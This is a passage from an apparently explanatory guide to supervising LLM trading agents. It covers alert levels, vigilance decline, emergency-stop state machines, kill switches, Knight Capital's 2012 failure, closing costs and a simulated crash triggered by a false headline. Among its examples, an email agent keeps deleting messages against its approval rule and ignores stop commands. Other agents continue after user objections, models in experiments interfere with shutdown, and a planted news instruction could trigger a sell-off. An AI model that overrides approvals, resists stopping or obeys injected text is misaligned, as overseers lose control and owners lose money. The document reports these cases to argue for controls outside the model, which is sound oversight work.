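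The monitoring teams had plenty of alerts. One system generated 284 in six seconds, each for an order above $25 million. The team that normally read them was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk didn't escalate any, and as the market fell its staff called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

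The trader found the error at 09:07 on a different screen, which showed a rapidly growing short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of about $1.1 billion. A display for a trading agent can make the same comparison automatically by showing the approved quantity and value beside the actual ones.

### Which warnings should interrupt, and which should block

The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled every order before any reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and London added a $4 billion limit 11 days after the error. Rearranging the 711 warnings would not have been as reliable. If a warning describes an action the supervisor would never knowingly accept, the system should block that action instead.

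A check that can't get its data should also block the trade. Citigroup's software let the trader continue when it couldn't calculate the total value, even though the missing figure was a good reason to stop. The remaining warnings can then be few enough to read.

| Level | Examples from the running account | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Order above $40,000; order whose value code can't calculate | Code rejects the order, and the screen offers no override |
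| Interrupt | Exit rule not checked on time; records still differ after a second check; loss above $1,000 | The phone sounds until the supervisor responds; after five minutes, a second person gets the alert |
| Log | Fill at the expected price; small automatic purchase; decision to do nothing | The event appears in the feed and a daily digest |

Within a level, the most urgent alert should come first. The PRA describes a 2018 incident in which Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring tool did not rank alerts by value or deadline, and staff worked through them in sequence. They saw the rejected purchase, split it and sent orders for two million shares to the closing auction, but did not see the rejected sale until the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price,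 which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

The tool also failed to link the two orders. Grouping them would have shown one problem, a trade with only one side, instead of two separate rejections. Similarly, the 284 alerts of 2022 could have appeared as a single line with the trader's name and the combined value of $189 billion.

People learn to dismiss frequent warnings. In November 2020, a Citigroup trader closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the orders on, and later indicated that traders often got that pop-up because of data problems. This time, a software update had put unwanted limits on the orders. A supervisor can watch for the same habit by counting how often each warning leads to a change. A warning that appears 20 times a day and matters once a month produces about 400 false alarms for each real one, so it needs a better threshold or should be recorded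 in the log instead. Citigroup's auditors found in 2020 that, in some of the firm's systems, managers weren't monitoring how traders overrode such warnings.

Zhang and Li concluded that an outage that causes repeated failures should produce a different alert from an ordinary order error. AllPath lost access to a program it used for options trades and logged 18 errors over two and a half hours while trying to close option positions. The shares that went with those options had already been sold.

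A lack of alerts can also be a sign of a fault. In May 2021, a software bug at Citigroup switched off the check for duplicate orders, and the firm generated more than a million orders in one stock. The disabled check could not send a warning, and the exchange, rather than the firm, noticed the problem. The display should therefore show whether each check is running, and someone should regularly test each check with a harmless order that should trigger it.

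### How long people can keep watching

A supervisor probably couldn't make up for weak alerts by watching the screen for all 390 minutes of the American trading day, because people detect fewer brief targets the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this finding to Mackworth's experiments of 1948. Research cited in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* found that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

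Rare faults make the problem worse. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports an experiment in which each 110-second block contained 16 targets in one condition and two in the other. Over the session, the share of targets that participants missed fell from 29% to about 17% when targets were frequent, but rose from 40% to as much as 76% when they were rare. Correct responses to rare targets also became slower. Two targets are too few to make the figure for any single block reliable, but the trends clearly went in opposite directions. Serious faults in a trading account should be far rarer than two in 110 seconds.

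Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that a watcher's detection rate can fall either because the watcher has become worse at telling a target from the background or because they now want stronger evidence before responding. A clearer display should help with the first problem. For the second, a firm could make alarms easy to raise and not blame staff for false ones, which might have helped the desk that received Citigroup's 284 alerts.

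*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that users could describe having reduced their oversight but might not recognise it as it happened. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified failures across 695 incidents with AI agents, and in 152 of them an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail.

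Noticing a fault is only the first part of taking over. Some users in those incidents noticed the fault but had no time to prevent the damage. In 25 of 42 failed interventions with less autonomous agents, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. Typing an objection into a chat window is therefore a poor way to take control.

In the Citigroup case, a trader who knew the order well took about ten minutes to notice the error and another three and a half, with several attempts, to cancel it. Neither the experiments nor the incident collection timed a person taking over from a trading agent, so a supervisor has to measure this with drills. A colleague or a program can plant a fault in a paper account at an unannounced time and record when the supervisor notices it and when the agent stops.

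The result also helps to set the limits in code. If the drill takes 15 minutes, an agent stuck in a loop could spend $73,500 in that time by making one automatic purchase of $4,900 a minute. With the $10,000 daily cap, the third purchase would need approval.

### A notification for every trade

Robinhood sends a notification for every trade. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) offers a fair test of these notifications, which is whether people can use them to find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively.

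One strength of the notifications is that they come from the broker, so a customer can learn of an unexpected purchase even if the agent's own record is wrong. An alert at the moment of the fill would also have cleared up AllPath's 17-hour misunderstanding.

But the other two AllPath incidents involved no trade, so a notification for every trade would have revealed neither the four unwatched strategies nor the five orders that never existed. In the running example, the customer would be notified of the purchase of 300 shares, but not if the agent then crashed and the $97 exit stopped working. With 15 orders on a typical day, some of them filled in several parts, an important notification may also look like all the others.

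A notification for every trade therefore doesn't amount to supervision. Robinhood says in its disclosures that it does not supervise or monitor customers' agents, and that customers must monitor their positions and make sure the agent works as intended. According to The Decoder, FINRA recommends that brokers track what agents do and work out where human oversight is needed.

The most valuable addition would be an alert for a missed check, which must come from a separate computer or service because a crashed agent can't report its own crash. The agent sends a short signal there after each check of the $97 rule. If two signals in a row fail to arrive during market hours, the separate system calls the supervisor.

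## Building the emergency stop

A supervisor who gets an alert about the account will often want to stop the agent at once, but "stop" can mean four different actions, each of which leaves the account in a different condition. In the running example, the agent holds 300 shares bought at $100, has an open order to sell them at $103, and keeps the $97 exit as a rule in its own software.

| Action | Effect | What remains |
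|---|---|---|
| Halt new orders | The agent can't send anything more | 300 shares and the $103 order; the $97 rule no longer works |
| Cancel open orders | The $103 order disappears | 300 shares; an agent that is still running can send another order a second later |
| Close positions | The account sells the 300 shares | Cash, and the $103 order if nobody cancelled it; an agent that is still running can buy again |
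| Withdraw credentials | The broker refuses the key or login that the agent uses | 300 shares and usually the $103 order |

Trading Technologies, which makes software for professional traders, has separate controls for several of these actions. A risk administrator can disable trading for one user, one account or the whole company. Traders cancel orders on another screen, and a third control stops a running algorithm. Separate controls are useful in normal trading, but nobody should have to visit three screens in an emergency. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, similarly expects a single decision to be enough to withdraw all orders, though it does not insist on one button.

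A simple design has two buttons, one for a halt and one for an emergency close. The emergency close halts the agent, cancels its orders, sells its holdings and then withdraws its credentials, and the steps need to happen in that order. Whether closing is wise depends on the position and the market.

### The stop as a sequence of states

Programmers would build the emergency close as a state machine, which is always in one named state and moves to the next only when a check succeeds. The times below are starting points for a heavily traded share during market hours.

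| State | What the control does | Check that ends the state | If the check fails or time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Lets the agent trade within its limits | The supervisor presses the button, or an automatic rule trips | No time limit |
| Halting | Blocks every new order from the agent | Two reads of the broker's order list, 3 seconds apart, show nothing new | After 10 seconds, withdraw the agent's key |
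| Cancelling | Cancels open orders, protective ones last | Every order is cancelled, filled, rejected or expired | After 10 seconds, query each order and ask again; after 30, tell the supervisor to phone the broker |
| Closing | Reads the position from the broker and sends one reduce-only order for that quantity | The order has finished and the broker reports no shares | After 30 seconds, query the order; once it has finished, send another for the remainder only |
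| Flat and confirmed | Compares positions, orders and fills with the broker's report | Two reads, 10 seconds apart, show no shares and no open orders | Return to cancelling if anything reappears; show "unconfirmed" if the broker doesn't answer |
| Locked | Withdraws the agent's key if it still works, and keeps the block on | An authorised person restarts the agent | The lock never expires |

A timeout never counts as success. The control can repeat a query, try another route or call a person, but it doesn't move from cancelling orders to closing positions just because 30 seconds have passed.

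The halting check needs two reads because an order may already be on its way to the broker when the block takes effect. The control should also save its state to disk before each step. Otherwise, if the software crashes halfway through closing, it could restart in the running state. If the account holds 20 different shares, the control can cancel orders and close the position in each share separately, so that one stuck order doesn't delay the other 19 sales.

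A broker's reply to a close request can look successful even when a position failed to close. Alpaca, an American broker for customers who trade through software, returns a separate result for each position, according to its *Close All Positions*, and one of those results can be an error even when the overall reply arrives normally. NinjaTrader's *Liquidate Positions* call can fail because the session is closed or the market has too few buyers, and its error message explains only the first failure. On Alpaca, closing orders sent outside market hours wait for the next open, according to *close_all_positions*, Glama's directory entry for the broker's agent tools. A supervisor who presses the stop button at 8 p.m. should see "sale waiting for 9:30 open" rather than "stopped", because the account is still exposed to overnight news.

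### How a stop can leave the account short

Suppose the price is $102.98 when the supervisor presses emergency close, and a badly designed control sends everything at once.

| Seconds | Event | Shares held |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Supervisor presses the button | 300 |
| 0.1 | Control sends a market order to sell 300 and a request to cancel the $103 order | 300 |
| 0.2 | A buyer takes all 300 shares at $103 | 0 |
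| 0.3 | The market order sells 300 more at $102.98 | −300 |
| 0.4 | The broker rejects the cancel request because the order has already filled | −300 |

The account owned 300 shares and sold 600, so it is now short 300, assuming the broker allows short selling. The agent has halted, so no exit rule covers the new position. If the shares open at $110 the next morning, the loss is about $2,100.

The main defence is to find out what happened to the $103 order before selling anything. An acknowledgement of the cancel request isn't enough. Brokers and exchanges send each other orders in a standard message format called FIX, and FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* warns that the status "pending cancel" does not mean the order has been cancelled.

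One of its worked scenarios closely resembles this race. A customer asks to cancel a half-filled order for 10,000 shares, and the broker acknowledges the request. The other 5,000 shares then trade. The report of that trade still carries the status "pending cancel", because this status takes precedence over "filled". The broker then rejects the cancellation as too late. Code that reads only the status would miss the fill, so it must also read the executed quantity. Cboe's *Cancel Reject Message Fields* lists the same "too late to cancel" reply for the exchange operator's American stock markets.

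Once the order has finished, the control sells any remaining shares. If none of the order filled, it sells 300 shares. If 100 shares filled before the cancellation, it sells 200, and if all 300 filled, it sells none.

#### Reduce-only orders

A reduce-only order protects the account even when the timing goes wrong. Deribit, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange, gives an example that parallels the running one. A trader buys bitcoin at $3,900, then places a reduce-only order to sell at $4,000 and a reduce-only stop at $3,800. Whichever order executes first closes the position, so the other has nothing left to reduce. Deribit also automatically shrinks reduce-only limit orders when the position shrinks.

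Both sell orders need the reduce-only flag. Suppose only the emergency sale has it. If the $103 order fills first, the exchange rejects or ignores the emergency sale, and the account is flat. But if the emergency sale fills first, the $103 order is still open and can take the account short when the price rises. An agent should therefore mark its exits as reduce-only when it places them. The flag can also help during an overload, when Binance throttles orders but, according to its *General Info*, exempts those that reduce a position.

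Reduce-only flags are common on derivatives exchanges, but share brokers handle the problem differently. Tradier has separate order types for selling and selling short, and Public's *Place short order* instructions require the customer to mark a sale that opens a short position. The supervisor should test whether the broker rejects an ordinary sale of more shares than the account holds.

Other brokers reserve shares for each open sell order, which keeps the account from going short by accident but can also block an emergency sale. In a thread on Alpaca's forum, *Insufficient qty available for order*, a customer tried to sell 184 shares and learned that none were available because sell orders from earlier days were still open and had reserved them. At such a broker, the $103 order in the running example would reserve all 300 shares, and the emergency sale would fail. Similarly, Saxo warns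 developers that they can't attach a closing order to a position that already has both a take-profit and a stop order. Cancelling the open orders first and waiting for confirmation deals with all of these cases.

#### Unique identifiers

If a reply goes missing and the control sends the sale again, the account can sell twice, much as the agent could buy twice after a server error. To prevent this, the control gives the sale a unique identifier and saves it before sending. If no reply comes, it asks the broker about that identifier. Alpaca's *Placing Orders* guide describes this lookup, and Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, requires its customers' identifiers to be globally unique. If the control has to resend the order, it uses the same identifier, so a broker that enforces uniqueness will reject the copy. Many programs generate a new identifier for every attempt, so the broker treats the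 copy as a new order. Identifiers don't prevent the race with the $103 order, because that is a separate order with its own identifier.

### Cancelling everything can remove the protection

A halt disables the $97 rule, so a careful supervisor might replace it with a stop order placed with the broker. The stop order still protects the shares after a halt, but a "cancel all" request removes it along with the order at $103.

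The gap hardly matters if the emergency sale goes through a second later, but it can greatly increase the loss if the broker rejects the sale and nobody notices until the next afternoon. Suppose the shares open at $92 and drift down to $85. The stop order would have sold them near $92, for a loss of about $2,400. Without it, the account still holds the shares and has lost $4,500.

For a plain halt, the control should cancel only orders that could increase a position and leave protective ones in place. For an emergency close, it can cancel the $103 order first, then the stop order immediately before the sale. If the sale fails, the control puts the stop order back. Outside market hours, it can keep the stop order until trading opens, then cancel it and sell.

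### A button outside the model

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to seek approval before acting. In February 2026 it began deleting emails anyway and carried on despite repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Yue said the agent had lost her instruction when its software condensed the conversation to save space. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her description of running to the computer that hosted the agent because she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent halted only when she killed its processes.

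This is one user's account of an email agent, but a trading agent that takes its stop command through chat has the same weakness. The model has to interpret the command like any other text, and the software may not pass it on until the current task finishes. In some laboratory experiments, language models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Agentic Trading's *ADR-0007* (2026), a design record for a trading-agent platform, allows commands such as stop, pause and flatten (close the position) to be issued only by button, not through chat. A request to "flatten the loser" may be ambiguous, and a news article in the model's context could contain a planted instruction to sell everything. A button press also leaves a clear log entry with the user and time. The designers considered letting the chat model prepare a command for the user to confirm, but rejected this because the model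 could still prepare the wrong one. The chat model may still explain the risks and suggest that the user press a button. The record includes no test results, but its reasons are sound, and the only drawback is a slightly less convenient chat.

The emergency stop also needs its own credentials. If it shares a key with the agent, revoking that key disables the stop too. An agent stuck in a loop might also use up the requests that the broker allows per key, and the stop's requests would then fail.

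A separate key can also have narrower powers. Kraken's *Cancel All Orders* function accepts a key with permission to "cancel & close orders", which is separate from the permission to create them. If a broker has no such option, closing positions requires a key that can place orders, and the emergency stop's code should restrict its use to reducing positions.

Finally, the stop should reach the broker by a different route from the agent's orders. If the agent runs on a home computer, the supervisor could use the broker's app over a mobile connection and keep the broker's telephone number written down nearby. A firm can run the stop on a separate server. CME Group's *AutoCert Cancel Behalf user manual* describes an optional feature that lets one of a firm's connections to the American futures exchange cancel orders sent through another.

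### What the broker and the exchange can add

A halt inside the agent's software is quick and can distinguish a protective order from a new purchase, but it fails if that software has crashed or caused the fault. Controls at the broker or the exchange still work in those cases, though they tend to be less selective about which orders they stop.

| Where the control sits | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
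| Agent's software | Can apply detailed rules about which orders to keep | Fails with the software or its computer |
| Broker | Can halt, cancel and close, and has the account's official record | Depends on the broker's systems and on market hours |
| Exchange | Works even if the firm's own systems fail | Cancels and blocks but doesn't close positions; usually open only to firms |

The simplest control at the broker is a setting that suspends trading on the account. The documentation of py-alpaca-api, a software library for Alpaca customers, lists one called "suspend_trade". The supervisor should check that the agent's key can't switch trading back on and that the setting doesn't block the closing sale.

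An exchange's kill switch can create the same conflict between halting trading and closing positions. CME Group's *Kill Switch* blocks new orders in less than a second and cancels existing ones, although the cancellations can take longer. It doesn't cancel orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before the market opens. Once someone activates it, the affected connection can send only the messages that keep it alive, so the firm can't use that connection to send closing orders. A firm that wants to close its positions should therefore keep the exchange's kill switch as a backup in case its own halt fails, or have another route ready for the closing orders.

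#### When the connection fails

Some exchange controls work automatically. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* service cancels orders when a connection is lost. If no message arrives for longer than an agreed interval, the exchange sends a test message. If it receives nothing by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the orders. With a 30-second interval, detection takes about a minute.

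The service has several gaps. It doesn't cancel orders that the customer marked as good until cancelled or good until a set date. It also does nothing after a normal logout, so an agent that logs out before shutting down leaves its orders in the market. When the exchange doesn't allow cancellations, the service runs but fails to cancel orders. CME offers all its risk services on a best-efforts basis and tells customers to check their orders after a lost connection.

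Several cryptocurrency exchanges offer individual customers a timed cancel-all, often called a dead man's switch. The customer's software starts a countdown at the exchange and has to keep resetting it. If the resets stop, the exchange cancels the orders. Kraken's *cancel_all_orders_after*, BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout*, Binance's *Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (TRADE)*, Orderly Network's *Cancel all after* and Bullish's *Cancel All Open Limit Orders after Delay* all work this way, though Bullish has marked its version as outdated.

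| Exchange | Suggested countdown | Suggested reset | Orders it cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 60 seconds | Every 15 to 30 seconds | All in the account |
| BitMEX | 60 seconds | Every 15 seconds | All |
| Binance | 120 seconds | Every 30 seconds | All in one instrument |
| Orderly Network | None given | None given | Ordinary and algorithmic |
| Bullish | None given | None given | Limit orders in one trading account |

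The countdown is longer than the reset interval so that a brief network fault doesn't cancel every order. With a 60-second countdown and a reset every 15 seconds, three resets in a row can fail to arrive without triggering a cancellation. A shorter countdown removes orders sooner after a real failure but causes more accidental cancellations.

The last column of the table matters because a timer that cancels every order in the account will also remove a protective stop order at $97, while one that cancels only limit orders may leave it. None of these timers closes a position, so in the running example the supervisor could return to find the account still holding 300 shares with no exit order in place.

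An ordinary timer also can't detect an agent that is connected but trading badly, because the agent keeps resetting it. A separate program can reset the timer instead, but only after confirming that the exit rule ran on time and that the agent's record matches the broker's. According to BitMEX's announcement *Dead mans switch enabled for API keys with order cancel permissions*, a key with the order-cancel permission can operate its timer. This makes the setup safer because the program doesn't need permission to buy anything.

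After Kraken's timer fires, it stays off until the customer's software restarts it. An agent that reconnects and resumes trading without restarting the timer is no longer protected. Kraken also advises customers to disable the timer before scheduled maintenance, because otherwise it cancels all their orders when the exchange comes back online.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router malfunctioned and stayed connected to the market for about 45 minutes. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

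| Date or time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a routing function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the step that told Power Peg when a customer's order was full, and doesn't retest it |
| From July 27, 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages, and a technician misses one of eight servers |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | Automatic emails begin to report the error "Power Peg disabled"; staff receive 97 before the market opens |
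| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts to send orders without stopping |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading |

The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. Seven servers handled the flag correctly, but on the eighth it activated the old function, which could no longer detect that an order was complete. Knight's router produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

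The 97 emails could have let Knight fix the fault before trading began, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

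Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers still contained the old function and further customer orders activated it there too. The SEC doesn't say when staff made this change, so its findings don't show how much of the loss the change caused.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million per minute of the malfunction. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called it the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

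Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technology team tried to diagnose the problem while the router was live. A supervisor would make a similar mistake by editing an LLM trading agent's instructions, or restoring last week's version, while the agent can still send orders. Restoring the old version might activate a worse fault. The supervisor should lock the agent before diagnosing the problem. Even a prompt disconnection would have left Knight with positions to sell or buy back, so its staff also needed a plan for closing them.

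### Rehearsing the stop

An untested stop may fail because of an expired key or a changed setting that nobody would notice on a normal day. The supervisor can rehearse most failures with a simulated broker, a small program that replies like the real one but can delay, drop or repeat messages on command.

| Fault to inject | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The agent sends an order every second and ignores chat messages | The button blocks it without the model's help |
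| The $103 order fills while its cancellation is pending | The control finds no shares and sends no sale |
| The broker accepts the sale, but its reply never arrives | The control finds the sale by its identifier and doesn't send another |
| The sale stops after 100 of the 300 shares | The control sells only the other 200 |
| The agent's computer loses power | The stop works from another device |
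| The broker rejects the sale after the stop order has gone | The control restores the stop order and calls the supervisor |
| The stop's own key has expired | A routine check raises an alarm before anyone needs the button |

Each run should record two durations, both measured from the moment the supervisor presses the button. Time to last order ends when the broker accepts the agent's final order, excluding the closing sale made by the control itself. Time to confirmed flat ends when the second of two matching reads shows no shares and no open orders. The broker's timestamps are better evidence than the agent's because a malfunctioning agent may also keep an inaccurate log.

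For a position of 300 shares in a heavily traded company, reasonable first targets would be to stop new orders within five seconds of triggering the stop and to confirm within one minute that no shares are still held. An agent that sends a $4,900 order every second could still buy about $24,500 of stock in those five seconds if the daily cap on automatic purchases had also failed. The supervisor should repeat each test perhaps ten times and judge the control by its slowest run, since an average can hide one run that took four minutes.

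A simulated broker is only as realistic as its programmer makes it, so the supervisor should also run the full sequence with a single share in the real account. This costs little and tests the actual keys, permissions and telephone number. CME requires firms to pass a certification test before they can use one connection to cancel orders placed through another.

Rehearsals can also cause losses. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight used test data in a weekend recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate automatic quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A drill should therefore end with a check that every system has returned to live data and that no simulated broker or test key remains in place.

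The rehearsal should include the restart, when the supervisor may be under pressure to resume trading. In a firm, one person could write down the cause of the stop, and a second, who isn't responsible for the agent's profits, could approve the restart. A retail customer has no one else to approve it but can set a rule to wait until the next trading day. In either case, the agent resumes with a new key, a freshly started timer and approval required for every order.

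The agent must not be able to clear the lock, and the lock should not expire on its own. A supervisor can't rely on the exchange for this. At Cboe's futures exchange, for example, the kill switch cancels orders and blocks new ones, according to Cboe's *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)*. A 2021 notice in FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill Switch” functionality via Secure Web API* states that a firm using the software version has to contact the exchange's trade desk to lift the block on the same day. But the block doesn't carry over to the next trading day, so an agent with a working key could start trading again in the morning.

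## Choosing between halting the agent and closing its positions

Even with a reliable emergency stop, the supervisor has to choose between its two buttons, halt and emergency close. A halt stops a faulty agent but leaves its position exposed to the market. An emergency close removes that exposure but gives up any recovery in the price, and selling costs most when prices are falling and buyers are scarce.

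The choice depends partly on what has gone wrong. If the agent is sending duplicate orders but the 300 shares are still a reasonable holding, a halt solves the problem. If the agent has built a position the supervisor never wanted, a halt leaves that position open, which is the larger problem.

### What it costs to close

For 300 shares of a heavily traded company, the main cost is the small gap between the prices at which other traders will buy and sell. If the best buyer bids one cent below the middle of that gap, selling costs $3. A large position costs more because the sale itself pushes the price down. Researchers estimate this price impact with the square-root law:

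cost fraction = Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, daily volume is the total amount traded in a day, and Y is a constant of roughly 1. According to *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011), the law holds approximately across different markets, periods and trading styles.

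With Y = 1, closing a $10 million position equal to 10% of daily volume, in a share with 2% daily volatility, costs 0.02 × √0.1 = 0.63%, or about $63,000. If volume then halves and volatility triples, the position equals 20% of daily volume and closing costs 0.06 × √0.2 = 2.7%, or about $268,000. The formula needs the volatility and volume at the time of the sale, because a control that used last month's averages would still show $63,000.

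Holding the position is also riskier in the stressed market, where a typical one-day move in its value is $600,000 rather than $200,000. Closing it costs about 32% of a typical day's move in the calm market and 45% in the stressed one. Volatility raises the closing cost and the typical move in the same proportion, so the increase in this ratio comes entirely from the lower volume. High volatility alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a halt, but a lack of buyers is a better one.

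These figures are rough, partly because the law gives the price change from the first trade to the last, while the first shares sell near the starting price. If the price falls along the square-root curve as the order fills, the average cost is two-thirds as much, or about $42,000 and $179,000, before fees. The constant Y is also uncertain. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) puts it at about 0.5 for American shares, which would halve every estimate. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias.

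The stressed estimate is less reliable. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the law works relatively well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, and the stressed order is 20%. The price also responds to everyone's orders combined. If other traders sell another 30% of daily volume alongside the original 10%, the law predicts twice the impact, since √0.4 is twice √0.1.

Developers can easily overlook these costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that only 47 of 80 trading systems reported explicit transaction costs in their evaluations. If a strategy is tested without these costs, an emergency close will appear to cost nothing.

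### Selling in stages

The square-root law applies to large orders that a trader splits into many small ones, so the $63,000 estimate already assumes a sale in stages. A single market order for the whole position would probably cost more.

Within the normal range, selling more slowly does not reduce the impact predicted by the formula in *The "double" square-root law* (2025), and it leaves the unsold shares exposed to the market for longer. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) describes the square-root law as only a good first approximation, so it can't determine the exact pace of the sale. A sensible plan for the $10 million position might be ten orders of $1 million over half a trading day. The seller would then account for about a fifth of trading during those hours.

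The supervisor can also sell only part of the position. Selling half removes half the exposure for about $22,000 (0.02 × √0.05 × $5 million), roughly a third of the cost of selling everything. If the other half is sold soon afterwards, the two sales will probably move the price as much as a single large one would, and most of the saving disappears. These calculations are unnecessary for 300 shares of a heavily traded company, which the control can sell in one order.

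### Limit prices and closed markets

In a falling market, a closing order without a limit may fill at a very low price that lasts only a few seconds. An order with a limit slightly below the current price is nearly as quick and rules out the worst prices. With the shares at $97, a limit of $96 on a sale of 300 shares gives up at most $300. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design in a simulated exchange, where an urgent order can trade up to about 1% beyond the best price and the exchange cancels whatever remains.

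However, the price may fall past the limit and leave the shares unsold. The control can lower the limit every 30 seconds, for example from $96 to $95 and then $94, and alert the supervisor if the last order fails. The supervisor should choose the lowest price in advance, because it's hard to decide calmly while the market is falling.

When the market is closed, the supervisor must decide whether to queue a sale for the opening. If the shares open at $92, a queued market order sells them at that price, while a limit order at $95 leaves them in the account. Some brokers allow trading outside normal hours, but fewer buyers are present then. The closure at least gives the supervisor several hours to check the news and decide.

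### Positions with several legs

Options need more care, because closing the legs in the wrong order can increase the possible loss. In the earlier bull put spread, the agent sold a put with a $100 strike and bought a protective one at $95. If an emergency control sells the $95 put first, the worst loss rises from $400 to almost $10,000 per contract. If it buys back the $100 put first and fails before selling the other, the account is left with a put whose value can't fall below zero.

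The control should therefore first close the legs that create an obligation and then sell the ones that protect against it. Likewise, if an account owns 300 shares and has sold three call options against them, selling the shares first would leave the calls with no limit on their possible loss. AllPath's option orders failed for two and a half hours after its shares had been sold, but the harm was limited because Zhang allows the agent only to buy options, never to sell uncovered ones.

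A single order that closes both legs avoids the problem, if the broker accepts one. The order also needs a limit price, because individual options trade much less often than the underlying share and have a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose the $100 put costs $7 to buy back and the $95 put sells for $1.50. Closing the spread then costs $5.50 a share, but holding both puts to expiry can't cost more than $5 a share, the difference between the strikes. A limit below $5 ensures that closing the spread costs less than the most it could lose at expiry.

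An options position can also change after a halt. The buyer of the $100 put can exercise it early, which forces the halted account to buy 100 shares for $10,000 per contract. Options also expire, often quickly. Wang and Saxena report in their options study that contracts expiring on the day of the trade made up a record 66.2% of S&P 500 index-options volume in July 2026. A halt screen should therefore show the next expiry date.

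Uncovered short options are the clearest case for closing positions rather than only halting the agent. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped 18%, a fund that had sold uncovered gas options told about 290 clients that their balances were gone. The clients could also owe their broker money. Halting new orders would have left the options the fund had already sold open.

### Four hundred agents and one false headline

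The arguments so far treat each account separately, but many agents may react to the same event. Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* as part of FARSIGHT, their framework for rating the safety of trading agents.

The first step was to measure how three language models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market snapshots three times. Each snapshot contained recent prices and a position of 300 shares, either just bought or already down 3%. Half the snapshots also included an unsourced report that the company was under SEC investigation. The model had to decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and specify a number of shares.

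When shown the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the position. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall.

Gemini also appeared to recognise a famous hoax from its training data. It sold in only 28% of decisions when shown a false 2013 news tweet about an attack on Barack Obama, but in 96% when "the President" replaced his name. Recognising old hoaxes is little protection, because an attacker would write a new one.

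The researchers then built a market in one stock worth $100 a share and ran it for one hour in one-second steps. Selling pushes the price down, and does so more strongly after recent volatility. Other traders buy whenever the price is below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares, as in the running example, and decides every 240 seconds using the probabilities measured for one of the models.

That interval comes from TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several model-run "analysts" debate each trade. In its fastest configuration, its median decision time over five runs was more than 240 seconds, while conventional trading algorithms typically take less than a tenth of a second. A crash can do most of its damage before such an agent decides, which is another reason to keep the halt outside the model.

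The false headline appeared ten minutes into the simulation. With no agents, the price fell by 0.1%. With 400 agents, it fell by at least 5% in every run, to an average low about 9.6% below the starting price. The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners had lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with doing nothing.

The 400 agents held 120,000 shares in total. When a single seller sold the same number over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%. The agents pushed the price down further because each sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within about four minutes.

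Wang and Saxena tested three controls outside the model. A fast halt blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once its loss exceeds 3% of a full position. The third control lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, including tests with two ordinary waves of selling.

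| Controls | False headline | 120,000 shares sold over 10 minutes | 220,000 shares sold over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
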